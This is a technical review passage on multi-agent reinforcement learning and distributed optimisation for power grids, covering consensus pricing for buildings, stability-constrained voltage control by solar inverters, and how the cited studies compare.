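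Optimal power flow adds the physics of the lines. The squared current on a line equals (P² + Q²)/v, where v is the squared voltage, P is the active power that does useful work, and Q is the reactive power, which does no net work but shifts voltages. This equation makes the problem non-convex, because the mean of two possible flows usually violates it. A convex relaxation replaces the equals sign with "at least", which allows more current than the physics requires. Excess current wastes energy, so the cheapest solution often contains none, in which case it also solves the original problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, note that distributed versions use methods such as ADMM, and that optimal power flow needs an exact model of the grid and may take too long to solve when demand changes quickly.

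### The same generators over two periods

Now suppose demand is 100 MW in a night hour and 400 MW in an evening hour, and add an empty battery that stores energy without losses. An algorithm that minimises only the current hour's cost never charges the battery, because charging requires extra output now.

| Plan | Output at night | Output in the evening | Prices | Total cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
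| Each hour by itself | 100 MW | 400 MW | 20 and 40 | 12,000 |
| With a battery of 100 MWh | 200 MW | 300 MW | 26.67 and 33.33 | 10,667 |
| With a battery of 150 MWh or more | 250 MW | 250 MW | 30 and 30 | 10,500 |

Ramp limits, which restrict how fast a generator can change its output, have a similar effect. Suppose there is no battery and generator 2 can add at most 50 MW from one hour to the next. If each hour is optimised separately, generator 2 stands idle at night and reaches only 50 MW in the evening, and the total cost is 12,375 euros. Running it at 25 MW during the night saves 188 euros, even though generator 1 could produce that power more cheaply then.

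If the generators know both demands in advance, these problems are still convex, and the generators can solve them by consensus, with one price per hour. Uncertainty changes the problem more. Suppose the battery holds 100 MWh and the evening demand is equally likely to be 100 or 400 MW. The best amount to store is then 67 MWh. If the demand were known, the best amount would be nothing for 100 MW, 75 MWh for 250 MW (the average), and the full 100 MWh for 400 MW. Under uncertainty, the generators also need a plan for each outcome, so the solution is a policy.

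Devices that respond late can make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose that in every step the generators order a correction equal to the whole shortage. If they respond immediately, a shortage of 150 MW disappears after one step. If they respond one step late, the shortage in successive steps is 150, 150, 0, −150, −150 and 0 MW, and this cycle repeats forever.

### Buildings that share only a limit

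A price can still coordinate agents over time if they affect one another only through a shared limit. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies buildings with solar panels and batteries. Each building decides how much power to take from the grid and its battery, and can postpone some of its demand. The buildings minimise their electricity bills while keeping their average total grid consumption below a limit c.

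Each building learns alone, in simulation, to maximise

−(its electricity bill) − λ·(its grid consumption),

where λ is now an extra charge for using the shared capacity. The policy takes λ as an input, and training covers values from 0 to 15, so the building learns how to behave at any price in that range. A second, private price discourages it from postponing demand forever.

The buildings agree on λ only once they are running. In every step, building i raises its own price λ_i if it consumes more than an equal share c/N and lowers it if it consumes less. It then moves λ_i towards the average of its neighbours' prices, so each message needs to contain only one number.

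Amaya-Corredor and colleagues simulated seven buildings for 3,000 hours, with a limit of 27 per cent of peak demand. Two of the buildings needed twice as much energy as the others. With consensus, the buildings met both the limit and their demand, but without it the same policies met the limit only by postponing more and more demand. An equal share was too little for the two large buildings, so their prices rose to the cap of 15. When neighbours average their prices, unused capacity in the small buildings offsets the extra consumption of the large ones. No coordination can help if the limit is too tight, and at 20 per cent of peak demand the method failed even with consensus.

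A central version of the method, which updates a single price from the buildings' true total consumption, had costs only 0.086 per cent lower on average over ten paired runs. Both versions used the same learned policies, so the small gap shows that agreeing on the price locally adds little to costs. It does not show that the policies are close to optimal. Both versions used only 44.9 of the permitted 47.1 kWh, so the comparison did not test them at the limit.

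The price settled at 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with central updates. This may be because the averaging rule gives more weight to buildings with more neighbours, as the plain averages did when three agents settled on 22.7 instead of 23. The price difference evidently had little effect on the policies.

The method works because the buildings' dynamics are separable, meaning that one building's actions do not change another's battery or demand. Once λ is fixed, each building faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and its policy remains valid whatever the others learn. Each building does its own long-term planning, and together they only have to find one common price. The best achievable value of the combined objective, including the term λc for the limit, is a convex function of λ, even if the individual learning problems are not convex. The method therefore has most of the advantages of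 consensus optimisation.

Separability also reduces the computation needed, because buildings of the same type can share a policy. Two policies, trained in 27 minutes, served groups of up to 1,000 buildings. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the disagreement between prices stays bounded. They also prove that the resulting breach of the limit stays bounded if consumption changes smoothly with the price and the policies are nearly optimal. They do not prove that the whole method reaches the optimum.

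The limit applies to long-run average consumption, so the buildings may exceed it in any hour. Such a limit would be too lax for the street cable. The argument for separate training would also fail for the cable, because its temperature is a shared state.

### Inverters that move one another's voltages

Voltage control does not have this separable structure. Solar panels feed power into the grid through inverters, which can also inject or absorb reactive power. Each injection changes the voltage at every bus (a node of the grid), though usually less at distant ones.

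Suppose inverters 1 and 2 are connected at successive buses on a line. A unit of reactive power from inverter 1 raises the voltage by 1 at both buses. A unit from inverter 2 raises it by 1 at bus 1 and by 2 at bus 2. In every step, each inverter reduces its injection by k times the voltage error at its own bus. With k = 0.9, either inverter acting alone corrects its error, which is multiplied in each step by 0.1 for inverter 1 and by −0.8 for inverter 2. If both act, one pattern of errors across the two buses changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.36 in every step. The pair is stable only if k is below 0.76.

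The 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues introduced a simulated benchmark for this problem, with networks of 33, 141 and 322 buses that have 6, 22 and 38 learning agents respectively. Each agent controls one solar inverter and receives measurements from its own region. The agents are trained to keep all voltages within 5 per cent of the nominal value while using little reactive power.

The paper compared seven learning algorithms, and their ranking depended on the network and on the exact penalty for voltage errors. It then tested one of the better algorithms against central optimal power flow and against droop control, in which each inverter follows a fixed rule based on its own voltage. On the 33-bus network, all three kept the voltage at a difficult bus within the limits on a summer and a winter day. The learned policy lost more power than optimal power flow but less than droop control, whose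 settings may not have been the best. On the 322-bus network in winter, the learned policy changed reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased losses and voltage errors.

*Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) uses the same simulator but trains a separate estimator of constraint violations. A learned estimate does not by itself guarantee that the voltages will settle.

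### Policies that cannot destabilise the grid

*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) guarantees stability by restricting the shape of each policy. Each inverter measures only its own voltage. It must reduce its reactive power more strongly the further the voltage rises above the permitted range, and increase it more strongly the further the voltage falls below. If the response is also not too steep for the time between control steps, the voltages of the controlled buses return to the permitted range. This slope limit plays the same role as the limit of 0.76 in the example. Neural networks that can represent only such monotone rules also keep the system stable during learning.

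The proof uses a linear approximation of the grid, but the tests use the non-linear equations. The table gives the average number of steps until the voltages recovered, over 500 simulated disturbances per feeder (a branch of the distribution grid).

| Feeder | Tuned linear rule | Monotone policy | Unrestricted learning | Disturbances after which unrestricted learning failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
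| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | About 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | About 63% |
| 13 buses, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 buses, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

The monotone policies restored the voltages every time, but on the three-phase feeder with 13 buses they took more steps than unrestricted learning, which needed 5.4 in the cases where it succeeded. Those cases may have been the easier ones.

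On the smallest feeder, Feng and colleagues also tested central model predictive control, with a linear model of the grid and a horizon of 30 steps. It took 4.55 steps on average, compared with 4.47 for the learned monotone policy, and used slightly more reactive power. Both differences are small compared with the variation between disturbances. But predictive control took about 450 milliseconds to compute each decision, while the learned policy took 0.4 milliseconds.

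An earlier paper, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), limits the slopes of the policies in a similar way and reports an average cost 18 per cent below that of the best linear controller. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses monotone networks to help control the grid's frequency. It adds them to a controller that already relies on averaging between neighbours, so that learning can improve how the grid recovers from a disturbance without making the grid unstable.

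### What messages add

Monotone policies based on local voltages need no communication, but one voltage reading gives little information about the rest of the grid. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets inverters use readings from any buses they can communicate with. Stability then requires only that the policies are jointly monotone, meaning that between any two sets of voltages, the products of each inverter's change in output and change in voltage must not add up to a positive number. A single inverter may therefore inject more when its own voltage rises, if the other inverters' products offset its own. The paper guarantees joint monotonicity by deriving all the policies from convex neural networks.

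The simulated grid models the microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, with 49 buses and 13 controlled solar generators. The policies learned to imitate central optimal power flow from solved examples, so this is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The table gives the costs for one day outside the training data.

| Controller | Cost of voltage errors | Cost of power losses | Total |
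|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.06 | 0.31 | 2.38 |
| Learned, no communication | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Learned, full communication | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Central optimal power flow | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Full communication closes only about a quarter of the gap between local control and optimal power flow. Even with full communication, the inverters share readings from only the 13 controlled buses, and only once per decision instead of negotiating over many rounds.

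### A gradient from one's own voltage

In September 2026, Dong and Cui, in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, showed that inverters can sometimes improve a common objective without exchanging any messages, even during learning. Each inverter uses the simple rule from the two-bus example, with its own gain k_i. Let e_i(t) be the voltage error at bus i in step t. The team's cost is the sum of eᵀX⁻¹e over T steps, plus a penalty ½μ_i·k_i² for each gain, where the matrix X describes how reactive power at each bus affects the voltage at every other. The gradient is

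∂J/∂k_i = −2·Σ_t Σ_s e_i(s)·e_i(2t−1−s) + μ_i·k_i,

where t runs from 1 to T and s from 0 to t−1. It contains only the inverter's own gain and voltage record.

For T = 1, the first term is −2·e_i(0)·e_i(1). If the error has the same sign in two successive steps, the inverter has corrected too little, and this term pushes its gain up. If the sign changes, the inverter has corrected too much, and the term pushes its gain down.

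Each inverter can infer its effect on the whole network from its own later voltages, whereas agent 1 in the shared-battery example could not learn from its own data how much it harmed agent 2. This is possible because of the weighting by X⁻¹ and the symmetry of X, which means that reactive power at bus 1 affects the voltage at bus 2 exactly as much as reactive power at bus 2 affects the voltage at bus 1. The formula gives the exact gradient only for the linear model and this particular cost, and only while customer demand and solar output stay constant. Even then, it does not guarantee the best set of gains.

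Dong and Cui tested the method on a 33-bus feeder, simulated with the non-linear equations and 30 days of demand and solar profiles based on measurements from a working grid. Voltages were outside the 5 per cent limits for an average of 0.90 minutes a day, compared with 20.77 minutes with fixed gains. The average daily cost fell by 41 per cent. They compared the method only with the same rule using fixed gains, so the test does not show how it would perform against predictive control or a neural network policy.

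### Learning inside predictive control

Mallick and colleagues tested their combination of learning and distributed model predictive control on a simulated power system with four areas in a chain. Area 4 could not always meet its own demand and needed power from area 3. The agents began with wrong estimates of how strongly the areas affect one another, and demand varied randomly around the forecast. After training, the agent in area 3 sent a larger surge of power when demand rose in area 4, which kept area 4 within its limits.

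Over 100 test runs, the learned controller never broke the limits. It had lower costs than both an ordinary predictive controller and one that planned for many possible demands, even though both used the true model. The learned controller had adjusted its costs and safety margins to the random changes in demand. During training, its agents needed 50 rounds of ADMM and 100 rounds of averaging for each evaluation, much more communication than the inverters needed.

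### From simulations to real grids

None of these studies controlled a live grid. Several used real measurements, including the Californian data and the Portuguese demand and Belgian solar data in the 2021 benchmark, but the agents' actions affected only simulated voltages and batteries.

The experiment closest to a field test involved one-period dispatch. In *A Novel Consensus-based Distributed Algorithm for Economic Dispatch*, Pourbabak, Luo and colleagues (2017) ran their algorithm on a cluster of credit-card-sized computers using VOLTTRON, a software platform for distributed control. This tested the computation and the messages on real hardware. They also checked the algorithm's accuracy against a central one in a simulated 29-node system.

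These papers do not show whether any utility already uses such methods. Feng and colleagues say the lack of explicit stability and safety guarantees is an obstacle to deploying reinforcement learning on power systems. Droop control, by contrast, is part of IEEE 1547, a standard for connecting solar inverters and similar devices to the grid.
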